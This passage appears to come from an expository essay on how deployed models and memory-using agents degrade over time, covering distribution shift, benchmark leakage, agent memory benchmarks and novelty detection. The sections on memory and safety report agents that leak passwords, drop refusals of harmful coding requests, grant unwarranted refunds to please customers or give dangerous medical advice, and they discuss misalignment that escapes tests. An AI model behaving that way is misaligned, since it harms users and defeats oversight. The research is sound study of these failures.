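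The study's results on text varied by task. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, the models that initially predicted star ratings best also had the fastest-growing errors. When models sorted research papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, most lost only about three points of AUC, probably because the pretrained encoder behind them had already learned the vocabulary. The study does not separate decline caused by novel inputs from decline caused by changes in the correct answers.

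### Hospital models and calibration

The hospital results in Wild-Time come from the records of over 40,000 patients, with training data from 2008 to 2013 and tests on later years. The 18-point drop in AUC for predicting deaths is uncertain because the later score had a standard deviation of about nine points across three training runs that differed only in random seed.

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Doctors also need the model to be calibrated, meaning that of the patients it gives a 10% risk of death, about 10% die. Calibration often fails first in clinical models, because better treatment can lower every patient's risk without changing their ranking much.

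Suppose a model correctly gives 5,000 patients a 4% risk of death and another 5,000 a 16% risk, so about 1,000 die. Years later, treatment has halved both risks, and about 500 die in a group of the same size and mix. The AUC falls only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.8%, but the model now predicts twice as many deaths as occur. A hospital that gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk above 10% would still select all 5,000 in the higher-risk group, although their true risk is now 8%.

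This is concept shift, because the same patient now has a different chance of dying. The inputs are not novel, so an out-of-distribution detector would have nothing to flag. Halving every prediction restores the calibration without retraining, but the hospital has to compare predicted with actual deaths to find out that the correction is needed.

Other changes affect a model's inputs but not the patients themselves. In October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes. A common illness recorded under its new code was a novel input to a model trained on the old codes. Wild-Time's hospital models use diagnosis and treatment codes as inputs, and the change falls within their test period, so it may account for part of the drop. This is hard to check because the records, for privacy, date admissions only to within three years. A decline caused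 by the new codes would occur within a single month, as did the change in patients that led one hospital to withdraw its sepsis alert during the pandemic.

### Language models and the news

A language model has a training cutoff, the date its training data end. Questions about later events test how a model performs if it isn't updated as the world changes.

The longest record of this kind is Daily Oracle, a set of questions that Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, generated from each day's news. From the start of 2020 to the end of 2024, the average accuracy of the models they tested fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice ones. (Dai and colleagues report these as declines of 21.55% and 11.33%, which are percentages of the starting accuracy. In points, they are 13.9 and 6.6.)

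The models' accuracy began to fall well before their training cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in April 2024, correctly answered 81.2% of the true-or-false questions about 2020, 74.4% of those about 2023 and 64.3% of those about 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that this happened because the web contains less text about recent events than it eventually will. The decline was often steeper after the cutoff. GPT-4, whose cutoff was April 2023, scored 66.8% on multiple-choice questions about 2022, 56.4% on those about 2023 and 51.6% on those about 2024.

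These numbers combine several effects. A 2023 model can answer a question about 2021 from memory but has to forecast the answer to one about 2024, which is harder for anyone. Refusals also count as errors, so Mixtral 8x7B, which often declined to answer, fell to 36.0% on true-or-false questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. An operator who treats a refusal as a safe handover to a human would calculate a much smaller rise in failures. In autumn 2024 the researchers also switched to different models to write the questions. Without a newly trained model for comparison, like the one in the yearbook study, we can't tell how much harder the later questions were.

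Other tests disagree about whether accuracy drops sharply at the cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) finds that accuracy on medical guidelines falls roughly in a straight line with the year of the guideline, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), by contrast, estimates where a model's training data end by looking for sudden changes in accuracy on 1,713 questions about news that was hard to guess. Both patterns are plausible, because text about a new guideline accumulates for years after its publication, whereas a model either has or has not encountered the result of an election. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) adds that a model's effective cutoff varies widely between sources of data, so a model may be up to date on one subject and years behind on another.

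Medical questions also provide a clear case of concept shift. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that eight language models did much worse on questions whose answers had changed with new evidence. The models often gave the old answer, which the older literature in their training data supported.

### Some subjects age and others do not

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024, adding one month at a time. They then measured the perplexity of each month's model on text from other months. Perplexity is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next piece of text. Because text from some months is harder to predict, they compared every result with that of a model trained on the whole period.

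Their logarithmic scores for one three-billion-parameter model, converted to percentages, show how far its perplexity was above or below that of the comparison model:

| Test text | From about the date of training | From later dates |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −1% | +16% |
| News sites | 0% | +10% |
| Wikipedia pages | +2% | +6% |
| Stack Overflow (programming questions) | +5% | +15% |
| Manuals for PyTorch, a library from 2016 | 0% | +19% |
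| Manuals for NumPy, a much older library | +7% | +7% |
| Mathematics questions | +3% | +1% |

The model's predictions got much worse on later PyTorch manuals but no worse on later mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if novelty were the cause, since young software gains new functions with each release and algebra does not. But perplexity doesn't distinguish novel inputs, such as new functions, from concept shift, such as a changed default setting. Higher perplexity also doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. Li and colleagues tried to measure accuracy instead but found the results too noisy to be useful.

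The variation between subjects matters more to an operator than the average. A support agent for a software company may need new training data within months, while a mathematics tutor built on the same model could run for years without it.

### What search can repair

To let models look up recent facts, Dai and colleagues gave them a news archive and a keyword search that returned the five most relevant articles. Mixtral became more accurate as the archive extended closer to the date of the question, but its accuracy dropped on questions dated just after the archive ended. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with an archive that stopped before the model's own knowledge cutoff than with no archive. Search therefore moves the cutoff to the date of the newest document, so someone has to keep adding documents.

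Accuracy still declined over the years, whatever the archive's end date. For most models, it declined even when the researchers supplied the article from which they had made the question. Accuracy then approached 90%, so the article made up most of the loss, but reading comprehension should not depend on the year of the text. Dai and colleagues think the models' internal representations of language and the world were out of date, though harder articles or a change in the questions could also explain the decline. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024 with a single keyword search, and current systems that search repeatedly may recover more of the lost accuracy.

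Training on newer text seems to improve accuracy only slightly on questions about the future. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested six small models on Daily Oracle-style questions about events after all of their training data. The base models scored about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training on more recent web pages improved five of the six and raised the average across all six by 0.028. Outdated language can therefore explain only a small part of why these questions are hard, at least for models of this size. The rest of the difficulty comes from having to predict events that have not happened yet.

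### Memory and leaked test questions

Measured accuracy can also fall because the original score was too high. If test questions leak into a model's training data, the model may repeat memorized answers, and its accuracy will fall on new questions.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much training on benchmark questions can raise a model's scores. The researchers trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of the questions from six benchmarks. The average score on those benchmarks was 42.5% for the first copy and 53.3% for the second. Someone who later tested the second copy on new questions of equal difficulty might well report a drop of about 11 points, even though the model had not got worse.

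Benchmark leakage is a current problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that recent base models, which are trained only to predict text, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of 89 well-known programming tasks but only 62.5% of slightly modified versions. Some of that gap may be because the modified tasks are harder.

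Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* that whether a model's accuracy drops after its training cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written. Researchers have often treated such a drop as a sign that older test questions had leaked into the training data. The team had a language model turn theorems from recent mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 problems that each took several steps to solve. Across 26 months of papers, eight models did slightly better on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average, perhaps because the later papers were easier.

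The researchers then blanked out words in the abstracts of papers from the same collection and asked models to fill them in. This time, accuracy fell after the cutoff, by between 0.7 and 2.3 points for three of the models. On a similar set of abstracts, three older models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points. On a set of programming problems where accuracy was known to drop after the cutoff, there was no clear drop once the problems were reworded without changing their solutions.

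To see why, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in an open model's training data and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated problems. Models seem to answer fill-in-the-blank questions largely from memory of the text, which ends at the cutoff, and to solve generated problems by working them out, which they can do just as well for papers published after the cutoff. The researchers warn that leaked material may still be present even when accuracy does not drop.

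The support agent's company could be misled in the same way. Suppose 40% of the questions in its launch test had leaked into the model's training data, and the agent got all of those right while failing on 1.18% of the rest. The test would have shown a failure rate of about 0.71%. If the agent then failed on 1.18% of questions in live use, its failure rate would appear to have risen by two-thirds, even with no novelty or distribution shift. The company could avoid this error by comparing live weeks with one another instead of with the launch test.

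### Steady, stepwise or absent

Some frozen models have kept their accuracy on later data. *RegimeFormer* (2026) describes a protein model that its developers froze and then tested on laboratory measurements released later. The correlation between predicted and measured rankings changed by −0.006 (95% interval −0.020 to +0.007), well within the 0.05 loss they had decided in advance to tolerate, though it rose in some experiments and fell in others. Chemistry does not change from year to year, so the right answers stayed the same, and the new proteins were evidently similar enough to the old ones for accuracy to hold. The rainfall and mathematics results fit the same explanation.

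Where accuracy does decline, published curves tend to look smoother than the decline any one operator sees. Suppose ten models each fall from 90% to 70% accuracy overnight, one in each of ten successive months. Their average falls by a steady two points a month, though no single model declined gradually. Vela and colleagues draw their curves through thousands of trials with different starting dates, Holzinger and Colletti average over training years, and Dai and colleagues plot a five-month moving average, which would spread a one-day collapse over five months. Wild-Time excluded sudden drops. The evidence for gradual decline is strongest where the cause is gradual, as with fashion in photographs or the slow build-up of text about recent events, while new diagnosis codes and pandemics produce abrupt changes.

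Whether novelty rises steadily or all at once matters for a company that relies on regular retraining. If the ten-point rise in the support agent's novelty share is steady and the company retrains every 13 weeks, the new requests cause roughly 150 extra failures between retrainings. If all ten points arrive in the week after a retraining, they cause 90 extra failures a week, or about 1,170 by the next retraining.

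## What happens to AI agents that run for a long time

A frozen model that stores nothing can get worse only if its inputs or the right answers change. An agent with a memory can also get worse because its notes and conversation history from earlier sessions become part of every new input. Researchers can isolate the effect of the memory by keeping the agent's model frozen and asking the agent the same questions early and late in its deployment.

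### AgingBench

AgingBench, a benchmark from Zhu and colleagues, measures how long agents with frozen weights stay reliable. Its first version, from May 2026, covered 7 scenarios and 14 models in about 400 runs of 8 to 200 sessions. In a typical session, the agent reads its memory, does a task and answers test questions. A memory system then condenses the conversation into notes for the next session.

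The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of decline. Compression errors occur when the system shortens its notes and loses details, so that a particular dose of medicine becomes "a daily medication". Interference errors occur when the right fact is still stored but the agent confuses it with a similar one, such as John Smith with John Smyth. Revision errors occur when a fact changes but the agent keeps using the old one, for example by treating a premium plan as active after the customer cancels it. Maintenance errors follow operator actions such as clearing the history or replacing the model. Only revision errors start with a change in the outside world, and someone has told the agent about that change.

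Zhu and colleagues lead their project's website with four figures. One compares how often code from two Claude models passed its tests, and the other three concern memory. The detailed results in the first version of the paper show how much the memory figures vary from model to model.

| Figure on the website | Where it comes from | Detailed results for the same scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Recall fell by up to 85% over 10 sessions | GPT-4o-mini, keeping its own notes in the OpenHands agent software | GPT-4o-mini scored 0.15 on recall, and six other models scored 0.46 to 0.74 |
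| Memory policy alone changed the half-life 4.5-fold | Careful and careless summaries of research papers | With careful summaries, the half-life went from 6.2 to 5.9 sessions for one model and from 4.9 to 7.4 for another, while two models never lost half their score |
| Performance dropped 67% after one clearing of the history | An assistant that handles several kinds of task | Changes in score ranged from −0.50 to +0.21 |

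The half-life here is the number of sessions until an agent loses half its score, whereas Ord measured it in human task time. Most of these runs lasted 8 to 12 sessions, so "never" means not within about a dozen sessions.

Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark for the current version of the paper, which contains none of the three figures. The benchmark now tests six models with ten memory systems in six scenarios, over histories of 50 to 200 sessions. The user states each test fact within the first eight sessions. In one history, the user mentions that their library membership number is 46912. Later sessions add an uncle's number, a cousin's number and ten more like them. The model must give the user's own number at session 8 and at later checkpoints up to session 50, and the right answer is always 46912.

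The results depend on both the model and the kind of memory. An agent can reread the whole history every time, search a store of raw conversations, keep a notebook that it edits after each session, or keep the latest session in full and a running summary of the rest. These are the shares of facts that three of the models got right at session 8 and at session 50:

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
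|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Search of raw conversations | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Own notebook | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Running summary | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

The newest model did not decline at all when it could see the whole history, so long use does not inevitably make an agent worse. A better model helped much less with search, where the right fact was always stored but similar facts displaced it from the results. The running summary did badly with every model. It is limited to about 2% of the word count of the history it replaces, so it has to leave out most details.

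The pattern of decline is more informative than its pace. The 50-session histories contain as much competing material as an ordinary 200-session history, and all the conversations are artificial, so a company could not use them to predict how many weeks its own agent will last.

Even a small dependence on memory could matter, though. Suppose 2.4% of the support agent's requests depend on something a customer said long ago. If the agent's recall of such facts dropped by 37 points, as it did for GPT-6 Luna with search, its overall failure rate would rise by about 0.9 points, enough to account for the whole rise from 1.18% to 2.08% with no increase in novel requests.

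Comparing the old agent with a fresh copy would not reveal this decline. A fresh copy has no record of the library card and would get almost none of these questions right, so the old agent would look better even at 62%. Wiping the old agent's memory would lower its score further. The company has to compare the agent with an earlier snapshot of itself to detect lost knowledge, then restore that snapshot's notes or improve the memory system to repair the loss.

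### Finding the stage that fails

Zhu and colleagues look for the cause of an error by replacing one stage of the agent's memory at a time with a perfect version. They first test the agent unchanged. They then give it every relevant note from its own store, which removes retrieval errors, and finally the relevant passages from the original conversations, which also removes errors made in writing the notes. If accuracy were 40%, 65% and 90% in the three tests, retrieval would account for 25 points of error, writing for another 25, and failure to use the right information for the last 10.

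On a benchmark question about which bank works with the user's budgeting app, six of seven memory systems gave the same wrong answer, a bank that works with someone else's app. Perfect retrieval from their notes corrected three of them. The other three needed the original conversations, because their notes had lost the bank's name or its connection with the app.

When GPT-6 Luna was given only the original passages, its error rate at session 50 was between 2% and 3% for six memory systems. When the researchers mixed the same passages into the material that the agent had retrieved, the error rate rose to 20% with Mem0 and to between 8% and 14% with four other systems. It stayed at 2% with plain search of raw conversations. Extra retrieved material can therefore cause errors even when the model also has the answer.

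Such losses can also be sudden. After session 24 of one history, a single update deleted 86 notes from GPT-4o-mini's notebook and left five, though nothing in the user's requests had called for this.

The current version does not test clearing a history, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 67% figure. It does test replacing the model that maintains the memory. The researchers made this change at session 30 and compared the result with an otherwise identical run that kept the original model. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, an additional 18% of the early facts disappeared by session 50. The opposite change saved 21%. The results varied widely between histories, but the averages suggest that an operator who rolls back to an older model should also protect the notes that the newer one wrote.

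### Whether memory makes agents less safe

Forgetting is not the only risk. An office assistant may remember a patient's diagnosis perfectly and mention it to somebody else.

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such violations become more common as harmless memories build up. They gave office assistants messages from a simulated medical practice, a simulated university registrar and real Enron mailboxes. After every 200 messages they saved a copy of the memory, then tested each copy with the same 40 requests without letting it store them. They also gave each request to the same model with no memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.

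For most of the eight memory designs, the rate of such violations rose with the amount of stored material. On the simulated messages, it reached 30% to 50% for designs that searched the whole history but stayed at around 10% to 20% for a design that favoured recent messages. Shuffling the messages did not remove the rise, so the amount and kind of stored material mattered more than its order.

Summaries could also mislead the agent. In one example, two emails listed severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees, and the memory system condensed these into a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in no email.

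The percentages overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. The stress test consisted of requests on which at least one design had already failed in a pilot run. A random sample showed the same trend at lower rates. The automated judge was also too strict. When a person checked 855 pairs of answers, only 81 of the 161 violations the judge had attributed to memory were real.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues found in an audit that the judge wrongly flagged about 17% of safe answers when the agent had a memory and about 5% when it had none. If false alarms also become more common as memory grows, part of the upward trend may come from the judge. They argue that false alarms cannot have created the trend, because the judge's mistakes do not depend on how much an agent has stored, but the audit makes this less certain.

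A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers hid unique strings of characters in the password files of two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and checked whether the strings appeared in the agents' output. Each of 20 tasks led the agent to follow a workflow note that it had written earlier and that could expose the passwords. The researchers varied only the amount of unrelated, harmless material around the note, from none to 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Exposures increased as material was added in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, they reached 2 of the 20 tasks (10%) on OpenClaw and 6 (30%) on SecLaw. These numbers are small, but the experiment didn't rely on a judge and the tasks stayed the same throughout.

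An agent can also become less safe by reusing strategies that worked on earlier tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software tasks and stored strategies that had worked. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4% of a set of harmful coding requests. With the strategies in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused only 54.4% of the same requests, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

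This before-and-after comparison does not show which feature of the memory lowered the refusal rate. The agent's context contained no strategies in the first test and was full of them in the second, so a long text about something else might also have lowered the rate. Pakhomov and colleagues controlled for length in their own study by comparing a correction with an empty note of the same length. However, Shao and colleagues found that telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%, which suggests that the content had some effect.

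The researchers also wrote 40 short histories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback, then gave them to seven leading models. One medical agent, whose history showed good feedback for reassuring users, advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in about 72% of cases with these histories, and in none when they had no memory. Because the researchers designed the histories to mislead, the 72% measures how easily memory can mislead a model rather than how often this happens in practice.

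In a simulation of customer service over 100 rounds, safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began offering refunds to please customers. The operator would need to know which conversation led to this behavior, because average exposure would be a poor guide to when this agent needed a reset.

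### Errors that the agent makes for itself

The record of an agent's own work can become an unfamiliar input. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the conversation contained earlier ones, which they called the "self-conditioning effect". Their task stayed the same at every turn, so only the text given to the model changed. If developers test an agent mostly on conversations without mistakes, a conversation in which it has already made ten is a novel input that the agent itself produced. The εT² result for imitation learning depends on a similar loop, in which mistakes lead to unfamiliar inputs and those inputs lead to more mistakes.

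Another possible explanation is that a model may continue a run of wrong answers because it resembles the poor work in its training data, which includes a great deal of poor work as well as good. In that case the errors come from familiar input rather than novel input. Removing the mistakes would help under either explanation, so the experiment with planted errors does not distinguish them.

The effect can be put into numbers for the support agent. Suppose it gets the first answer in a conversation wrong 1.18% of the time, and every mistake already in the conversation adds half a percentage point to the chance of another. The average error rate at turn t is then

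1.18% × 1.005^(t−1),

which passes 2.08% at about turn 115. The next conversation starts at 1.18% again, so the weekly failure rate rises over the year only if conversations get longer or the mistakes pass into the agent's permanent notes.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on operating a simulated vending machine over runs of more than 20 million tokens. Individual tasks, such as ordering stock and setting prices, were easy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. A model would misread a delivery schedule, forget an order or get stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages, and it seldom recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context filled up, so running out of context does not explain them.

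The simulated world was similar in good and bad runs, which suggests that small early errors grew into large ones. Later models have performed better. In *Vending-Bench 2* (2025), which simulates a full year, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into about $5,500 on average.

For about a month in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money, and at one point it claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Its customers were Anthropic employees who asked for tungsten cubes and talked it into discounts. Without a second copy of the shop for comparison, it's unclear how much of the trouble came from strange requests and how much came from the agent's own earlier messages.

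### The alignment drift hypothesis

A more speculative argument is that an agent could become misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) considers the hypothesis that a system which starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough changes to its weights or memory, even if developers keep removing the misalignment they detect.

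The argument compares alignment to the heat of a warm pot in a cold room. The pot is in an unusual state, and the random motion of molecules cools it. Alignment may likewise be an unusual state that most random changes would disturb. Developers can correct the faults their tests detect, but a fixed set of tests never catches everything. Testing removes systems with detectable faults and leaves those with hidden ones, so hidden faults accumulate.

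Clymer and colleagues themselves raise the main objection: misalignment that passes every test is also a very particular state, so there is no obvious reason why random change would lead to it. The hypothesis depends on three further claims: that hidden misalignment is possible in far more ways than alignment, that a model can move from one to the other without a noticeable loss of performance, and that long training tends to end in whichever kind of state is more common. Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

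Even if agents drift, the drift may slow over time. In one simulation of 10,000 agents, each agent had its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step. Developers removed the misaligned agents they detected and replaced them with aligned agents whose traits came from the surviving population. Agents that drifted quickly were soon removed, so the share of aligned agents fell only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If that share fell five percentage points between steps 10 and 20, it would fall about five more between steps 20 and 40, and another five between 40 and 80. Similar selection made the pooled failure rate fall when hard tasks dropped out of a mixture. However, when fewer agents were stable at the start, far more misalignment built up before the drift slowed.

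Clymer and colleagues ran a small experiment to test whether models drift when nothing selects for alignment. They used dilemmas in which a model could either be honest or protect its own freedom to operate. One prompt asked for technical advice on a law that would require an off-switch for AI. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned with fine-tuning and then less so, which does not fit a steady drift. Clymer and colleagues call the results mixed and inconclusive. Fine-tuning also changes a model's weights, so the experiment has little bearing on an agent whose weights stay fixed while its memory grows.

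One commenter on the post by Clymer and colleagues doubted that random damage would give a model new goals. Damage to a model's later training would more likely return it to the behaviour of the original text predictor, which might be incoherent but would not follow a plan. And if developers reward a model only for finishing tasks, any bad aims it acquires come from that reward rather than from drift. Clymer and colleagues themselves guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless in practice.

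Memory could still spread bad behaviour without random drift, as the refund agent illustrates. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* says the danger is likely to grow as AI systems become more capable and companies let them keep more state between tasks. It found that only Anthropic had explicitly discussed this danger for a particular model, in its risk report for Claude Mythos.

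### How much comes from the outside world

Very little of this is evidence that novelty in the outside world makes agents fail. AgingBench repeats its fact questions, and the two studies of memory and safety repeat their requests, so that changes in the outside world cannot explain the results. These studies show that memory alone can cause a decline, but not that it matters more than novelty, which they hold constant.

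The revision tests in AgingBench come closest to a changing world. In one history, the user keeps moving to a new coworking space and tells the agent each time. With search as its memory, GPT-6 Luna named the current value of a changing fact 97% of the time after 6 versions but only 32% of the time after 30. With the whole history in view, it still named the current value 83% of the time, although it could say how many versions there had been only 6% of the time. Accuracy on facts that never changed was 96% or higher in every test. This is concept shift, but no single update is unusual. The agent fails because it has kept too many old answers alongside the current one.

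The Enron mailboxes provide a way to measure both causes together. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents with and without memory through 1,867 emails sent to one employee between January 2000 and August 2001, as the company approached collapse. The running total of violations climbed for both agents, which the researchers attributed to increasingly sensitive email. But a running total climbs even when the failure rate is constant, so it doesn't show whether the rate rose. If they had plotted violations per hundred emails, they could have attributed any rise for the agent without memory to the emails, and any widening of the gap between the two agents mainly to memory. A rise for the agent without memory still wouldn't be enough to establish distribution shift, because an email about a secret deal can be harder to answer safely without being unlike earlier emails.

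## Detecting novel inputs and raising an alarm

In the running example, every request is either familiar or novel, but real requests arrive without that label. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether a request is novel from the request itself and the model's response to it. When the detector flags a request, the company can send it to a human before the agent answers. A growing number of flags can also warn the company that its customers' requests have changed overall.

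### Four ways to score an input

Researchers developed most novelty scores for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. Suppose a classifier sorts support requests into refunds, deliveries and account problems. For each category c it computes a raw score z_c, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = e^(z_c) ÷ Σ e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the categories. The simplest novelty score is the highest of these probabilities. Logits of 6, 1 and 0 give a highest probability of about 99%, and logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give one of about 40%. A detector would flag the second request, because the classifier has no clear favourite.

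The division discards some information. Logits of 2, −3 and −4 also give 99%, although each is four lower than in the first case. The energy score keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log Σ e^(z_j).

The energy is about −6.0 for the first request and −2.0 for this one. Higher energy means the request matches none of the categories strongly, so it may be novel.

Another score uses the network's features, the list of numbers h that it computes from an input just before the logits. The developer works out the average features μ_c of the training examples in each category, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category, in squared form, is

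min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

If the features vary independently, a value 5 units from the average adds 25 to the distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 1 for a feature with a standard deviation of 5.

The last score needs several models, trained on the same data from different random starting points. It measures how much they disagree:

disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of H(each model's probabilities),

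where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. If one model is certain that a request concerns a refund and another is certain that it concerns a delivery, the averaged probabilities are 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both models say 50–50, the disagreement is zero. The request is then ambiguous, but the models agree that it is.

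### Thresholds and grades

Turning a score into a detector requires a threshold. The usual method, which Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) follow in *AP-OOD*, is to set aside some familiar inputs and choose the threshold that lets 95% of them pass. This method requires no novel inputs, which is useful because future requests aren't available when the threshold is set. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar inputs, but the share of novel inputs it will catch remains unknown.

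Researchers mostly grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. (The AUC of the hospital models is the same measure, but compares deaths with survivors.) Guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that AUROC does not depend on how common novel inputs are. It therefore can't be used on its own to predict what share of a detector's flags will be right.

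The other common measure, the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, is defined in two opposite ways. Hofmann and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of novel inputs that also pass. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, set it so that the detector catches 95% of harmful prompts, and report the share of safe prompts that it wrongly flags. Low values are good in both cases, but a buyer comparing two products has to check which definition each vendor used.

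Suppose the support agent's detector catches 80% of novel requests and flags 5% of familiar ones. Its FPR95 is 20% by Hofmann and colleagues' definition. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its FPR95 is also 20% by the other definition, and its AUROC is about 96%. That would be respectable on most published benchmarks.

### How many flags are right

The same detector looks less impressive in the company's weekly figures.

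| Per week | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Novel requests flagged | 160 of 200 | 960 of 1,200 |
| Familiar requests flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 440 of 8,800 |
| All flags | 650 | 1,400 |
| Share of flags that are novel | 25% | 69% |
| Failures on flagged requests | 21 of 118 | 100 of 208 |

At launch, three in four flags are false because familiar requests outnumber novel ones by 49 to 1 and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones. A year later, most flags are correct, although the detector and its threshold have not changed. An engineer who tested the detector at launch might have concluded that it was useless and switched it off.

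Lowering the threshold makes the early weeks worse. With the bell-curve scores, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of novel requests would also flag 20% of familiar ones. The company would get 2,150 flags a week at launch, and 9% of them would be for novel requests.

The last row assumes that the agent fails equally often on flagged and unflagged requests within each group, novel and familiar. A person who reads every flagged request would find one failure for every 31 flags at launch and one for every 14 a year later. But only about 48% of the later failures are on flagged requests. Of the other 108, 24 are on novel requests that the detector missed, and 84 are on familiar requests that it correctly left unflagged. A perfect novelty detector would flag only the 120 failures on novel requests, or 58% of the 208 total.

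### Scores for language models

A language model that writes free text doesn't choose from a short list of categories, so it has no highest class probability to check. The closest equivalents are scores based on the probability it gives to each word fragment it writes. Hofmann and colleagues tested such scores on PEGASUS, an older model that they had trained to summarise BBC news. They gave it four kinds of unfamiliar text, including Reddit posts and articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Perplexity, one such score, averaged an AUROC of 64% when measured on the model's own output. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles it was 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

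CNN articles are a realistic test of novelty detection for a summariser trained on BBC articles, because they are close to the training data and still cause errors. According to Hofmann and colleagues, earlier researchers found that such a summariser often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

Measuring distance in the model's features worked better, with an average AUROC of 88%, but it still classified 92% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles as familiar. Hofmann and colleagues attribute part of the problem to averaging. A language model computes a separate list of features for every word fragment, and the standard method averages these over the whole text. Suppose every familiar text consists of two fragments, at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every novel text consists of two fragments at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the distance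 between them is zero, even though the texts share no fragments.

The paper's own method, AP-OOD, learns which fragments to weight before it measures distance. On average, it let 4.7% of novel texts pass as familiar, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method. For the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the share fell to 12.9%. On a translation model, it fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, so most novel texts still passed as familiar. A detector that works for one task may therefore not work for another, even if both involve text.

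T3, a system by Ganguly and colleagues, uses novelty detection to block harmful prompts. It compares each new prompt with about 40,000 safe ones and flags any that look unusual among them. It trains on no harmful examples, so in principle it can catch attacks that nobody has listed. When each system was set to catch 95% of the posts in OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best competing system flagged 75.2%.

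The comparison is easier than it looks because the safe prompts came from public collections of chatbot instructions, while the harmful ones in this test were tweets. A detector that only distinguished tweets from instructions would have scored well. Ganguly and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and report 75% fewer mistaken refusals than with traditional methods, which is better evidence. However, their argument assumes that an attack has to depart from ordinary language, but a fraudster can use ordinary language to ask a support agent to send a refund to a different account.

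Monitoring an agent also requires deciding what to score, because its input includes search results, tool outputs and its own notes as well as the customer's message. Averaging over all of it could hide one strange document in a long, ordinary conversation. A score for the whole input may also rise just because the agent's history is getting longer, which would look like growing novelty even if customers kept asking the same questions. Scoring each incoming message, document and tool result separately avoids both problems but produces more false flags per task. If each piece has a 5% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, a task with 20 pieces has a 64% chance of at least one.

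### Novelty is not failure

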